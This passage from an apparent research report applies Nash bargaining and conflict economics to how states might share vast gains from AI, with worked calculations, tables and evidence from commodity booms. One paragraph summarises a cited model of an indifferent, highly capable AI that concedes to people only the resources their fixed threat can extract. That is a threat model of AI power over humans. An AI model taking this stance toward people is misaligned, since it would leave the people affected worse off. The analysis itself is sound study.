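All these figures describe people and their household incomes. A government that cared only about its citizens' wellbeing, and spread the gains evenly among them, could adopt its citizens' γ. The closest evidence on whole countries is *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013), which compared average life satisfaction in up to 155 countries with national income per head. Life satisfaction rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of income, with no plateau. On one survey question the slope was more than twice as steep among countries above $15,000 a head as among poorer ones, which, taken at face value, would put γ below 1 for rich countries. But the study measures how citizens feel about their lives, not what their governments would sacrifice for a larger share. Governments also want armies and influence, and household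 budgets are a poor guide to how much they value those.

Present-day spending also reflects only the goods and services now available. If AI produced treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might value the resources to pay for them more than a curve fitted to that spending would predict.

Companies are usually assumed to have γ close to 0. Shareholders typically have small stakes in many firms, so even a large change in one firm's profits barely changes what an extra dollar is worth to them. This no longer holds when the gains are vast. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility has 1% of their wealth in an AI company whose value rises in line with its share of the surplus. If the total grows by half, the extra from a 90% share is worth about 238% of the shared gain to this investor, almost the same as with γ = 0. If the total grows a thousandfold, the company makes up most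 of the investor's wealth, and the figure falls to 23%. For a founder with nearly all their wealth in the company, it would be 8.5%, as for the individual in the table, unless the founder meant to spend the money on something without diminishing returns.

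## What a stronger fallback buys when the fallback stays fixed

The earlier calculations assumed that a stronger fallback moves the division from 50/50 to 60/40 however large the total is. When the total is far larger, a stronger fallback might move the division much less. John Nash's solution for how two rational parties would divide what they gain by agreeing gives the size of the move for any total and any curvature.

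In the simplest case, the total grows while fallbacks stay the same size. This happens if the parties can get the gains from AI only by agreeing. Kokotajlo's proposal to let each side destroy the other's new data centres would come close to this case. If each side could keep building AI alone, its fallback would grow too, and the results would be different.

### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considers two equally skilled bargainers who know each other's preferences. Each deal gives each of them some utility. Utility has no natural zero, so Nash sets zero at the outcome where the two do not cooperate, which makes every deal a pair of gains over that fallback. The two can also toss a coin to choose between deals, which makes every average of two deals available.

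Nash then sets conditions for a sensible way of choosing a deal. The two should never settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both should gain the same. And if they would choose a deal from a list, they should still choose it when some of the other deals are removed. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal for which A's gain multiplied by B's gain is largest.

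Utility has no natural unit either, so the proof can start by rescaling both parties' utilities until the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No other deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such a deal with the original one would give a product above 1. So every available deal lies inside a larger, symmetric set of deals whose gains add up to at most 2. In that larger set, symmetry and efficiency require the deal that gives each party 1. The parties would therefore also choose it from the available deals.

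In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. This does not mean that Bill did better, because each person's gains are measured on a separate scale. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would double the product for every possible deal, so the same deal would still be best.

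When money can stand in for utility, the solution gives both parties the same money profit, as in the even split of the gains in the 100-unit example. Nash allows this substitution only if utility is roughly linear in money over the amounts at stake. That assumption is safe for a pen and a whip but doubtful for a thousandfold expansion.

### When the parties choose their threats

In the 1950 version, neither person can affect the other's wellbeing without the other's consent, so neither has anything to threaten the other with. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations where threats matter.

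*Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) sets out the new game, which has two stages. First, each player chooses a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. Then, knowing both threats, each player demands an amount of utility. If the demands can both be met, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both carry out their threats.

The demand stage has too many solutions by itself. Suppose there are 100 units to share and both fallbacks are zero. Demands of 50 and 50 fit exactly, but so do demands of 70 and 30, and neither player can do better in either case by changing only its own demand. Nash dealt with this by making the limit slightly uncertain, so that players cannot be sure whether demands totaling close to 100 will fit. A player's expected gain is then its demand times the chance that the demands fit. If that chance depends only on the sum of the demands, asking for one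 more unit lowers it by the same amount for either player. But the extra unit adds a thirtieth to a demand of 30 and only a seventieth to a demand of 70, so the player asking for less has more reason to raise its demand. The demands are stable only when they are equal. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches the deal with the largest product of gains.

Players choose their threats with this second stage in mind. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) explains a simplification by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley for players who can pay each other. The largest total the players could get together is s. In a separate game, A tries to get as far ahead of B as possible and B tries to prevent it, and the resulting gap is d. In Nash's solution, A gets half of s plus half of d, and B gets half of s minus half of d.

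In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, A chooses a row and B a column, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The largest total is 3. If A threatens to play Top, it ends up one unit ahead of B whatever B does, so the solution is 2 for A and 1 for B. Considering only what each player can guarantee itself, an average of 0, would suggest an even split of 1.5 each.

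Only the gap, not the total, affects which threats the parties choose. If AI changes what they can achieve together but not the threats available to them, parties with linear utility will choose the same threats in a rich world as in a poor one.

A threat that would hurt its maker as much as its target leaves the gap between them unchanged and gains the maker nothing. Kohlberg and Neyman show how harm to the maker reduces a threat's value, using a project that gives four players 1 each unless the one who holds a veto blocks it, in which case nobody gets anything. Holding the veto raises that player's payoff from 1 to 1.5. If using it would make the holder lose c, the payoff falls to 1.5 − c/4, so the veto is worthless when c is 2 or more. The holder never loses c, because the players agree. A state that builds missiles or hurries its AI programme, by contrast, bears the burden of doing so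 whether or not the talks succeed.

Players in Nash's game must also carry out their threats, even though a player might prefer to back down once talks fail. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applies similar reasoning to bargaining with no fixed end, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem. A threat can then be what a party does while waiting for the other to give way, and racing during negotiations fits this description well.

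### Linear utility

Let S be the total that A and B can share if they agree, including what they have now. A's fallback is d₁ and B's is d₂, and A receives x₁ and B receives x₂. With linear utility, Nash's solution maximises

(x₁ − d₁)(S − x₁ − d₂)

Moving one unit from B to A raises A's gain by one and lowers B's by one, so the product is largest when the two gains are equal. This gives

x₁ = (S + d₁ − d₂) / 2

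With S = 100 and fallbacks of 40 and 20, A gets 60, as before.

Now suppose each party has 1 unit today and keeps it if the talks fail. With S = 10, A gets 5 units, or 5.5 if it raises its fallback to 2. With S = 1,000,000, the same investment takes A from 500,000 units to 500,000.5. A gains half a unit in both cases, which is worth the same with linear utility, so an investment that was worthwhile before the expansion is still worthwhile after it. The investment can look pointless in a rich world because it raises A's share by only 0.00005 percentage points, compared with five points when S = 10.

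Lowering B's fallback by one unit also gives A half a unit. The theory does not guarantee that B keeps what it has today. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that a party's fallback can be lower than what it had before the two sides met, so a peaceful agreement that both accept can leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never met.

A party gains as much from raising its own fallback as from lowering its rival's by the same amount only when the two have equal bargaining power. In the bargaining model that Mohseni uses, each party has a weight for its bargaining power, which includes advantages such as patience and speed. If A's weight is p, A gets its fallback plus a fraction p of the gains from agreement. Raising A's fallback by one unit then adds 1 − p to what A receives, while lowering B's by one unit adds p. With a weight of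 0.8, A would gain four times as much from lowering B's fallback as from raising its own.

People seem to respond to fallbacks less than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment with randomly drawn fallbacks, bargainers responded only about half as strongly as predicted to changes in either side's fallback, and moderate changes in the stakes did not alter that response. If states behaved the same way, improving a state's fallback by one unit would improve its settlement by about a quarter of a unit instead of half.

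In treaty talks, the extra share would probably take the form of concessions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state that is leading the race and deciding whether to join a treaty. Even if it has an 80% chance of winning without the treaty, it may do better by joining on equal terms, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. If it would still rather race, the state that is behind can offer better terms until joining is worthwhile.

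Fixed threats can lose their force if AI makes a limited stock of resources more productive instead of adding to it. Mohseni's model has one unit of resources, from which the AI gets more output as it becomes more capable. Suppose the AI no longer needs anything from people and does not care about them. Their only leverage is that they could destroy a fixed amount of output in a conflict. The AI will give up at most the fraction of resources that would produce this much output, and that fraction shrinks as the AI becomes more capable. People can live on less if AI also makes resources more productive in human hands. But if the AI's output per unit grows much faster than theirs, the share they can extract eventually becomes too small to leave them as well off as before AI.

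### Logarithmic utility

With logarithmic utility, A's gain from agreement is ln x₁ − ln d₁, and Nash's solution maximises

(ln x₁ − ln d₁)(ln x₂ − ln d₂), where x₁ + x₂ = S

One more unit for A now raises its gain by 1/x₁ and costs B 1/x₂. The product stops rising when (1/x₁) × ln(x₂/d₂) equals (1/x₂) × ln(x₁/d₁). Multiplying both sides by x₁x₂ gives the condition

x₁ ln(x₁/d₁) = x₂ ln(x₂/d₂)

The logarithms measure how many doublings each party gains over its fallback, so the party that gains fewer doublings gets more resources. With S = 1,000 and fallbacks of 2 for A and 1 for B, A gets 525 units, 8.0 doublings above its fallback, and B gets 475, 8.9 doublings above its own. A gets a slightly larger share because it has slightly less to lose if the talks fail.

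When the total is 10, the same doubling of A's fallback raises its share from 50% to 57.7%, because one doubling is a good part of the couple that each side stands to gain. When the total is a million, each side stands to gain about 18 doublings, so A's one extra doubling of fallback hardly matters and its share rises to only 51.3%.

A's reward grows from 0.77 units of resources to about 12,600. But a unit is worth only 1/500,000 as much to a party with 500,000 units as to a party with one, so the value of the reward falls from 0.143 to 0.025. That value is roughly 0.69/(2 ln(S/2) + 1.3), so it shrinks very slowly as the total, S, grows. Halving it from 0.025 would require S to rise from a million to about a trillion.

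Halving B's fallback raises A's share nearly as much as doubling A's own (to 52.3% against 52.5% when S = 1,000), because only proportional changes in the fallbacks matter under logarithmic utility. But A may be able to cut B's fallback much further. If A could cut it to a hundredth of a unit, A would get 62% of a total of 1,000, and 57% of a million. With linear utility, the same cut would gain A just under half a unit. So a party that expects its rival to have logarithmic utility has a special reason to threaten it with ruin.

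### Utility with a ceiling

With γ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/c, and A's gain from agreement is 1/d₁ − 1/x₁. The condition for the largest product is

(1/d₂ − 1/x₂) / x₁² = (1/d₁ − 1/x₁) / x₂²

As the total grows, 1/x₁ and 1/x₂ become negligible, so x₁/x₂ approaches √(d₁/d₂). With fallbacks of 2 and 1, A's share approaches √2/(1 + √2), or about 58.6%, rather than half.

After a large expansion, the deal takes both parties almost to the ceiling, so neither cares much about its share. A still gets extra resources because its fallback is half as far below the ceiling as B's. A therefore has half as much to lose if the talks fail, and B loses almost nothing by giving way. The extra resources are also worth almost nothing to A. When the total S is large, their value is about 0.293/S, which goes to zero as S grows.

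So a division can remain uneven in a very rich world even though the parties have almost no reason to invest in making it uneven. Judging the incentive to threaten by the shares alone would overestimate it with γ = 2 and underestimate it with linear utility.

The table compares the three cases (own calculations from the conditions above). Each party has 1 unit today, and A raises its fallback from 1 to 2 while B's stays at 1. All three utility curves have the same slope at 1 unit, so the utility figures can be compared with present costs. The last column shows the most A would give up from its 1 unit today if it weighted the present and the future equally.

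| Utility | Total S | A's share | Extra units for A | Extra utility for A | Most A would pay today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 55% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear | 1,000,000 | 50.00005% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | 57.7% | 0.77 | 0.143 | 0.13 |
| Logarithmic | 1,000 | 52.5% | 25 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| Logarithmic | 1,000,000 | 51.3% | 12,600 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
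| γ = 2 | 10 | 60% | 1 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| γ = 2 | 1,000 | 58.6% | 86 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| γ = 2 | 1,000,000 | 58.6% | 85,800 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 |

All of this assumes both parties have the same utility curve. When the curves differ, Nash's solution favours the party whose utility levels off more slowly, because it has more reason to hold out for the last units.

### The cost comes first

A party usually pays for a stronger fallback before it receives the larger share. In the first bargaining example, a party spent 4 units to add 20 units to its fallback, a price of 0.2 per unit. At that price, a party with linear utility would invest at every total in the table. A party with logarithmic utility that counted the reward only once would not invest even when the total is 10, because it would pay at most 0.13 per unit.

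A patient party would give up more to strengthen its fallback. The next table (own calculations) compares one year's spending with thirty years of the larger share, as before. It shows how much of that year's resources A would give up to double its fallback. It also includes γ = 1.26, which lies in the range that Layard and colleagues estimated from happiness surveys.

| Total S | Linear | Logarithmic | γ = 1.26 | γ = 2 |
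|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | everything | 99% | 89% | 50% |
| 1,000 | everything | 77% | 37% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | everything | 53% | 7% | 0.0009% |

If the investment costs 20% of a year's resources, it stops being worthwhile once total resources reach somewhere between 10 and 1,000 units for γ = 2, or between 1,000 and a million units for γ = 1.26. With logarithmic utility, the total would have to exceed 10²⁰ units.

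With fixed fallbacks, the argument from abundance holds if utility tapers off faster than a logarithm and the expansion is large enough to outweigh the parties' patience. With logarithmic utility, it holds only if a party cares little about the distant future or the threats are expensive. With linear utility, it fails however large the expansion is. These results don't depend on a risk of war or lost control, so they apply to the chip plants and stockpiles that Drexler's warning about greed doesn't cover.

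Even for γ = 2, the argument holds only if A must pay for its stronger fallback before the gains arrive. If A could pay out of its future share, by borrowing against it, say, or promising allies a cut, it would give up as much as 14.6% of that share, however large the total. The logarithmic party would give up at most 2.5% of its share of a million units. This reverses the order in the table, because a party near its ceiling loses little by giving up future resources, just as it gains little by acquiring them. Lenders would have to expect the expansion, and few today lend against a thousandfold growth in national income. As more of them came to expect it, the scarcity that now discourages threats would ease.

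As the total grows, the incentive to invest first disappears before the incentive to respond. Suppose A has invested and B has not. With γ = 2 and a large total S, A gained 0.293/S by investing first, while B would gain 0.414/S by raising its own fallback to 2 and restoring the even split. B gains more because it now has less, so each unit is worth more to it. If the investment costs an amount between these two figures, neither side has reason to start, but each has reason to follow. The prisoner's dilemma has then become a game in which each side prefers to stay unarmed as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Both figures go to zero as the total grows, so a large enough expansion also removes the reason to follow. In a smaller expansion, a state that suspects its rival of having started may invest, which gives the rival reason to invest too.

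## Gains that can be seized and gains that need agreement

A fixed fallback is a reasonable assumption when the gains exist only while the parties agree. But a state that leaves a treaty may keep building AI and robots, or seize some of its rival's. Its fallback then grows with the surplus, and strengthening its position adds a percentage of the total to its share instead of a fixed number of units.

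*Seizable gains* are the part of the surplus that a party could capture through conflict. *Cooperative gains* are the part that exists only if the parties agree.

### What a conflict would leave

A state that captures a rival's data centres intact can run its own AI on them. It can also use captured land, including its minerals and sunlight. A lead in AI can be seized in a slightly different sense, because a state whose AIs can design chips and run factories doesn't need its rival's consent to grow rich. It therefore loses little if relations break down.

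Trade is the most familiar cooperative gain. The most advanced chips depend on machines, materials and designs from firms in several countries, and a war between the United States and China would probably cut off many of these supplies. Cooperation can also improve safety. Both sides are less likely to lose control of their AIs if they agree to take their time, but this benefit disappears once either begins to race. States that trust each other can also spend less on guarding their data centres.

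Some gains that need agreement may become seizable. Chipmaking now depends on many countries, but a state with very capable AI might be able to rebuild the whole supply chain at home within a few years. Fast growth also shortens recovery from war. If a war destroyed 95% of a state's machines and its economy could double every year, it would recover in about 4.3 years, compared with 68 years at 4.5% growth. So the growth that makes the surplus vast also makes more of it seizable, leaving aside deaths and any loss of control of AI, which later growth cannot repair.

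### A contest over the whole total

Suppose first that the whole surplus is seizable. Economists who study conflict often assume that if A spends g₁ on arms and B spends g₂, A's chance of winning is

g₁ / (g₁ + g₂)

If both sides spend the same, each has an even chance of winning, and if A spends three times as much as B, A's chance is three in four. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of this research, explain that the formula follows if each side's performance in battle is its quantity of arms multiplied by a random factor drawn from an exponential distribution. The fraction can also stand for the share of the prize that each side gets in a settlement. The examples here use it this way because a party with logarithmic utility would never accept any chance of ending up with nothing.

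Each side has 1 unit today. It spends g of this on threats and consumes the rest. Later the two divide a total of S in proportion to what they spent. A chooses g₁ to maximise

u(1 − g₁) + u(S × g₁/(g₁ + g₂))

If A spends a little more, its share rises at the rate g₂/(g₁ + g₂)², which is 1/(4g) when both sides spend g. With linear utility, another unit of spending therefore brings in S/(4g) and costs 1, and the two are equal when g = S/4. If there is no growth, S is 2 and each side spends half of what it has. Once S reaches 4, each spends everything. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also find that two identical parties fighting over a fixed prize each spend a quarter of it. They add that a larger prize still leaves both better off, because each can expect half of it. In the example, the parties cannot borrow against S, so they cannot spend a quarter of it once it exceeds 4.

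Staying unarmed is not stable in this model. If B spent nothing, A could take almost the whole prize by spending a tiny amount.

With logarithmic utility, A's later utility is ln S + ln(g₁/(g₁ + g₂)). A's spending doesn't affect ln S, so A can ignore S when choosing how much to spend. If both sides spend g, spending slightly more lowers A's utility today by 1/(1 − g) per unit and raises its later utility by 1/(2g) per unit. These are equal when g is one third, so each side spends a third of what it has today, whether S is 2 units or a million.

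With γ = 2, the condition becomes g/(1 − g)² = 1/S. Each side spends 27% when S is 2 and about 0.1% when S is 1,000.

For any curvature, the condition is

g / (1 − g)^γ = 2^(γ−2) × S^(1−γ)

The table shows how much of today's resources each side spends (own calculations).

| Curvature | S = 2 (no growth) | S = 1,000 | S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
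| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.26 | 31% | 9% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

### Why the logarithm is the dividing line

Suppose A holds x units and can increase its holdings by 1%. It gains x/100 units, each worth 1/x^γ, so the reward is proportional to x^(1−γ). In the contest, A holds a share of S, so if S becomes a thousand times larger and the share stays the same, the reward changes by a factor of 1,000^(1−γ).

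If the gains can be seized and utility is logarithmic, that factor is 1, so the reward stays the same however large S becomes. With fixed fallbacks, a party with logarithmic utility lost interest in threats as the total grew, though very slowly.

For γ = 1.26, near the middle of the range that Layard, Mayraz and Nickell estimated, a thousandfold increase in S divides the reward by about six. If A weighs thirty years of the larger share against one year's spending, as before, it still spends 69% of that year's resources when S is 1,000 and 31% when S is a million. A party with logarithmic utility spends 94% whatever S is, and a party with γ = 2 spends 2.8% when S is 1,000 and 0.003% when S is a million.

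The party in the example has one unit to spend however large S becomes. Schroyen and Treich (2016) point out in *The Power of Money* that greater wealth makes winning a given sum less valuable but also makes spending less painful. In contests where people put in effort to win money, greater wealth reduces their effort. In contests where they pay money to win something that money doesn't measure, such as prestige or an ideological victory, greater wealth raises total spending if everyone becomes richer together. When both the prize and the spending are money, the result depends on the exact shape of the utility curve.

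The S^(1−γ) rule therefore applies to threats that a party invests in before the gains arrive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also consider parties that produce the prize themselves and divide what is left after both have armed. If the parties are identical and the simple formula above gives their chances, each spends half of its resources on arms, whatever the amount. If the formula instead gives their shares of the prize, curvature doesn't affect this spending, because each party wants as many units as possible. Two states that kept competing throughout a thousandfold expansion could thus waste half of it. With γ = 2 neither would mind much, since 250,000 units are worth nearly the same as 500,000, but with linear utility they would lose half the value of the future.

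The amount spent also depends on how strongly a small advantage in arms affects the outcome. Economists represent this by raising both sides' spending to a power m, so that A's chance of winning is g₁^m/(g₁^m + g₂^m). If A spends twice as much as B, its odds are 2 to 1 when m is 1 and 8 to 1 when m is 3. Schroyen and Treich cite estimates by the economist Sung-Ha Hwang that put m at about 0.7 for battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.4 for the Second World War. In the example with logarithmic utility, each side would spend 26% of today's resources if m were 0.7 and 63% if it were 3.4. If a small lead in AI quickly compounds into a decisive one, m could be very high. A higher m makes each side spend more, but the amount still doesn't depend on S.

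### When only part of the total is seizable

Real conflicts destroy some of what the parties are fighting over. In *Bargaining versus Fighting*, Skaperdas (2006) assumes that only a fraction θ of the prize survives a war and that both parties have linear utility. If they settle by splitting the gains from avoiding war, each spends θ/4 of the prize on arms, so the part that war would destroy does not add to their spending. If a tenth of the prize would survive, each side spends 2.5% of it, compared with 25% if war destroyed nothing.

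For parties with linear utility, it does not help that a gain is mostly cooperative if the seizable remainder is still large compared with what they have today. In the example, each side has 1 unit and spends all of it once a quarter of the seizable gains reaches 1 unit, which happens at 4 units of seizable gains. That is twice what the two sides own together today, but only 0.4% of the total if the total is 1,000 units.

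With logarithmic utility, a party's bargaining position depends on the ratio between the two fallbacks. Destruction shrinks both fallbacks in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. But it also gives both sides more to lose, which makes the division less sensitive to the ratio. If a fraction θ survives and the parties settle by Nash's solution, a 1% improvement in A's fallback and a 1% fall in B's raise A's holdings by 1/(1 + ln(1/θ)) percent. Each side's spending then falls as follows (own calculations):

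| Part of the total that survives conflict | Each side's spending, linear, as a share of the prize | Each side's spending, logarithmic, as a share of today's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 23% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 13% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.025% | 6% |

The fixed fallbacks of the previous section are the limiting case in which θ shrinks as the total grows. For γ = 2, making more of the gains depend on agreement reduces spending by at most half, but spending is already negligible when the total is large.

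### Gains from trade that war destroys

Another reason trade could make arming less attractive is that resources used for weapons can't be used to produce goods for trade. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) models two identical countries that dispute a resource such as land, oil or water. Each first turns some of its resources into weapons, and the rest goes into a common pool. If the countries fight, the winner takes the pool but has nobody to trade with. If they settle, they divide the pool, each makes its own kind of good, and they trade. The more the two goods differ, the more the countries gain from trade.

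When trade more than doubles total output, each country would rather have half the pool and a trading partner than the whole pool and no partner. War is therefore a bad prospect even for a country that is sure to win. But a country might still arm in order to get a better settlement, and whether it does depends on the rule by which the two divide the pool. Garfinkel and Syropoulos compared three rules:

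- *Splitting the surplus* gives both countries the same improvement over what they could expect from war.
- *Equal sacrifice* starts from the best outcome each country could hope for in a settlement and makes both give up the same amount.
- *Nash bargaining* picks the division with the largest product of gains, as in the previous section.

The table gives the share of its resources that each country spends on weapons, calculated from their formulas. Without gains from trade, that share would be 50% under every rule, the same as when both countries expect war.

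| Output with trade, compared with output without it | Equal sacrifice | Nash bargaining | Splitting the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 31% | 37% | 41% |
| 2 times | 0 | 20% | 33% or 0 |
| 3 times | 0 | 8% | 25% or 0 |
| 16 times | 0 | 0.3% | 6% |

Under equal sacrifice, arming stops once trade at least doubles output. A country's best possible settlement then leaves its rival with enough to be a good trading partner, so a stronger army would not improve the settlement. If the countries instead split the surplus, there can be two stable outcomes when trade multiplies output by between two and four. In one, neither country arms, because an even division with plenty of trade is worth more than winning nearly the whole pool by arming first. In the other, both arm because each expects the other to. Above a factor of four, the unarmed outcome is no longer stable, because a country that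 arms first can take nearly the whole pool and still leave its rival enough to trade with.

Under Nash bargaining, countries always arm to some extent. At the settlement, a slightly larger share would still benefit one country at the other's expense, so a stronger fallback always has some value. But countries arm very little when the gains from trade are large, even though each country's payoff in the model is its output, with no diminishing returns.

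This differs from the previous section, where parties with linear utility had the same incentive to invest at every total. The results differ because a unit invested in threats there used up a unit of today's resources, while here it is taken out of production, where trade would have multiplied it. Under splitting the surplus, if trade multiplies output by M, each country that arms puts 1/(1 + M) of its resources into weapons, because the output lost by making a weapon grows with M while the weapon's value as a threat doesn't.

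Something similar could happen with AI. If a chip can either run a factory that builds more factories or guide missiles, using it for missiles means giving up all the growth the factory would have produced. That is a large sacrifice in a fast-growing economy, so it discourages purely military threats. It discourages racing much less, because the chips and engineers that produce a lead in AI also produce growth, and racers mostly give up safety instead.

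*Rules less sensitive to threats.* Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, found the same ranking for disputes over land without trade. Two identical parties arm most if they split the surplus and least under equal sacrifice. Each gets half the land either way, so both are better off under equal sacrifice. They suggest this gives diplomats a practical reason to condemn threats even while their governments arm. A norm that weapons should not count in negotiations leaves less reason to buy them. In their numerical examples, though, no rule was best for both sides when the parties were very different and the disputed land mattered little to them.

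So an AI treaty that divides the gains according to something weapons cannot change, such as population, would discourage investment in threats more than one that reflects each side's prospects without a deal. But the stronger side would have to agree to ignore its strength.

### Fighting now to avoid arming later

In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, war never occurs as long as there is anything to gain from trade. They caution that this may not hold over many periods if countries can't commit to future divisions. The countries would have to arm again before each negotiation, while a victory might eliminate both the rival and the need to arm.

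Skaperdas works this out for parties with linear utility. In every period, the parties can either divide a prize or fight a war that settles ownership permanently but leaves only the fraction θ of the prize. If δ is the weight they give to next year relative to this year, they fight when

θ/(1 − θ) > 2(1 − δ)/δ

If next year counts half as much as this year, the parties choose war only if at least two thirds of the prize would survive it. If next year counts 95% as much, about a tenth is enough. The size of the prize doesn't appear in the condition, so a thousandfold expansion would make war neither more nor less attractive if it left the surviving share θ and the discount factor δ unchanged. The expansion might raise θ, however, if it let the victor rebuild quickly.

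The threshold is low for patient parties because peace in the model requires so much military spending. At the threshold, each side spends almost half of each year's prize on arms. The more a party values the future, the harder it bargains, and it expects each year's division to reflect the value of a permanent victory. Inspected limits on arms would remove most of this military spending and most of the reason to fight, but the model assumes such limits are impossible. It also assumes that each side is equally likely to win a war, that the loser gets nothing, and that war does no harm beyond destroying part of the prize.

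### What happens when a prize grows

Researchers have tested whether richer prizes lead to more conflict by studying countries that export commodities. World prices change for reasons that have little to do with any one producing region, so a price rise is something like an experiment that enlarges the local prize. In theory, a price rise could increase conflict because there is more to take, or reduce it because higher wages make people less willing to leave their work and fight. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, call these the rapacity effect and the opportunity cost effect.

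Dube and Vargas found both effects in Colombia's civil war. When coffee prices fell sharply in the late 1990s, violence rose more in municipalities that grew a lot of coffee. Wages there fell, which made it cheaper for armed groups to recruit. When oil prices rose, conflict increased in the oil region. In an earlier draft, they explain that the extra oil revenue increased local government budgets there, which gave armed groups more to take.

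Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined 46 natural experiments of this kind. They started from 3,346 records and kept only studies that used price changes from outside the region to estimate effects on armed conflict. To make the results comparable, they expressed each one as the change in conflict, in standard deviations, that follows a price rise of one standard deviation.

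On average, they found no effect (−0.001). Higher prices for agricultural goods reduced conflict by 0.021, and higher prices for oil and gas increased it by 0.010. Higher prices for minerals that people can dig up by hand, such as diamonds from riverbeds, increased it by 0.004. Prices for minerals from commercial mines had no detectable effect, though only four estimates covered them. These small estimates can imply large changes in conflict. For example, the agricultural estimate implies that a 190% rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 reduced attacks in coffee regions of Peru and Colombia by 55%.

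The agricultural result is less solid than the others. The individual studies disagree, and the estimated effect is −0.009 when real differences between them are allowed for, which could be due to chance. But some of the exceptions fit the explanation. In one study, higher banana prices increased conflict where large plantations grew the fruit but not where small farms with many workers did.

The studies in this group also seemed to show that farm prices had no effect on the outbreak of full civil wars. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, traces that result to how an earlier study measured prices. That study weighted each commodity by its changing share of a country's exports, so its price index also moved when export quantities changed, which political trouble can cause. With fixed weights, in data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007,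 a price rise of one standard deviation lowered the risk of a new civil war by about 30%, and by about half in sub-Saharan Africa. The estimates are statistically significant, but not by a wide margin.

Crops and oil differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell whether oil causes conflict because it employs few people or because armed groups can seize it. Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei (2022), in *Oil price shocks and conflict escalation*, came closer to separating these explanations by comparing onshore and offshore oil. Both need a lot of capital and little labour, but rebels can reach a well or pipeline on land much more easily. In 132 countries between 1962 and 2009, oil windfalls escalated conflict where the oil was onshore and de-escalated it where the oil was offshore. Andersen and colleagues suggest that rebels can loot onshore oil, whereas a government can safely spend offshore income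 on its own fighting capacity.

### From oil wells to AI

These studies give some support to the distinction between seizable and cooperative gains. A larger prize leads to more fighting when people can take it by force and can't make a better living by producing it than by fighting, but it doesn't in general.

The effect of coffee prices gives little reason for optimism about AI, because it works through wages. When coffee becomes more valuable, farms hire more people. If AI and robots do most of the work, a boom in output need not raise anyone's wages, and the surplus would resemble oil more than coffee. Governments could pay their citizens out of the gains, but a citizen who would receive the money whichever side won has less to lose by supporting a fight than a farmer who must leave the harvest.

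It is less clear whether AI is like onshore or offshore oil. According to Blair and colleagues, a commodity is easy to loot if it is valuable for its weight, takes little skill or equipment to produce, and is hard to defend. The file that contains a trained AI model is extremely valuable for its weight. A thief could carry it on a drive, but would need chips and power to use it on a large scale. A data centre is more like a commercial mine. Someone who captured one would need engineers and spare parts to keep it going, and its owner might wreck it first. Theft also leaves the owner with a copy of the model, so it reduces the owner's lead without reducing the total gains.

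The evidence also concerns fighting, while a threat investment is meant to bring about a better deal without a fight. If Andersen and colleagues are right about the mechanism in the offshore result, conflict subsided because governments became better armed, so a richer prize led to fewer battles but more weapons. Similarly, in nearly all the models above, the parties settle without fighting but spend heavily beforehand.

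Most of the conflicts in these studies were between governments and rebels in poor countries, whose fighters often had few other ways to make a living. Neither side had nuclear weapons or could expect its economy to double in a year. The prizes were also small compared with vast gains from AI. The rise in coffee prices that Blair and colleagues use as an illustration almost tripled the value of a harvest, which is equivalent to moving from S = 2 to about S = 6 in the contest example. Over that range, spending by a party with γ = 2 falls from 27% to 13%, while spending by a party with logarithmic utility stays at a third. No commodity boom has ever taken a government to S = 1,000, where the two parties' spending differs by a factor of more than 300.

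## The risks that a larger share must outweigh

So far in this report, the main drawback of threats has been the resources they use. Drexler puts more weight on the risk that a bid for a larger share ends in war or in a loss of control of AI. The earlier calculations assumed that a failed bid leaves a state with what it has today. Ruin is worse than that, and weighing it against a larger share requires some estimate of how much worse.

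### What survival is worth

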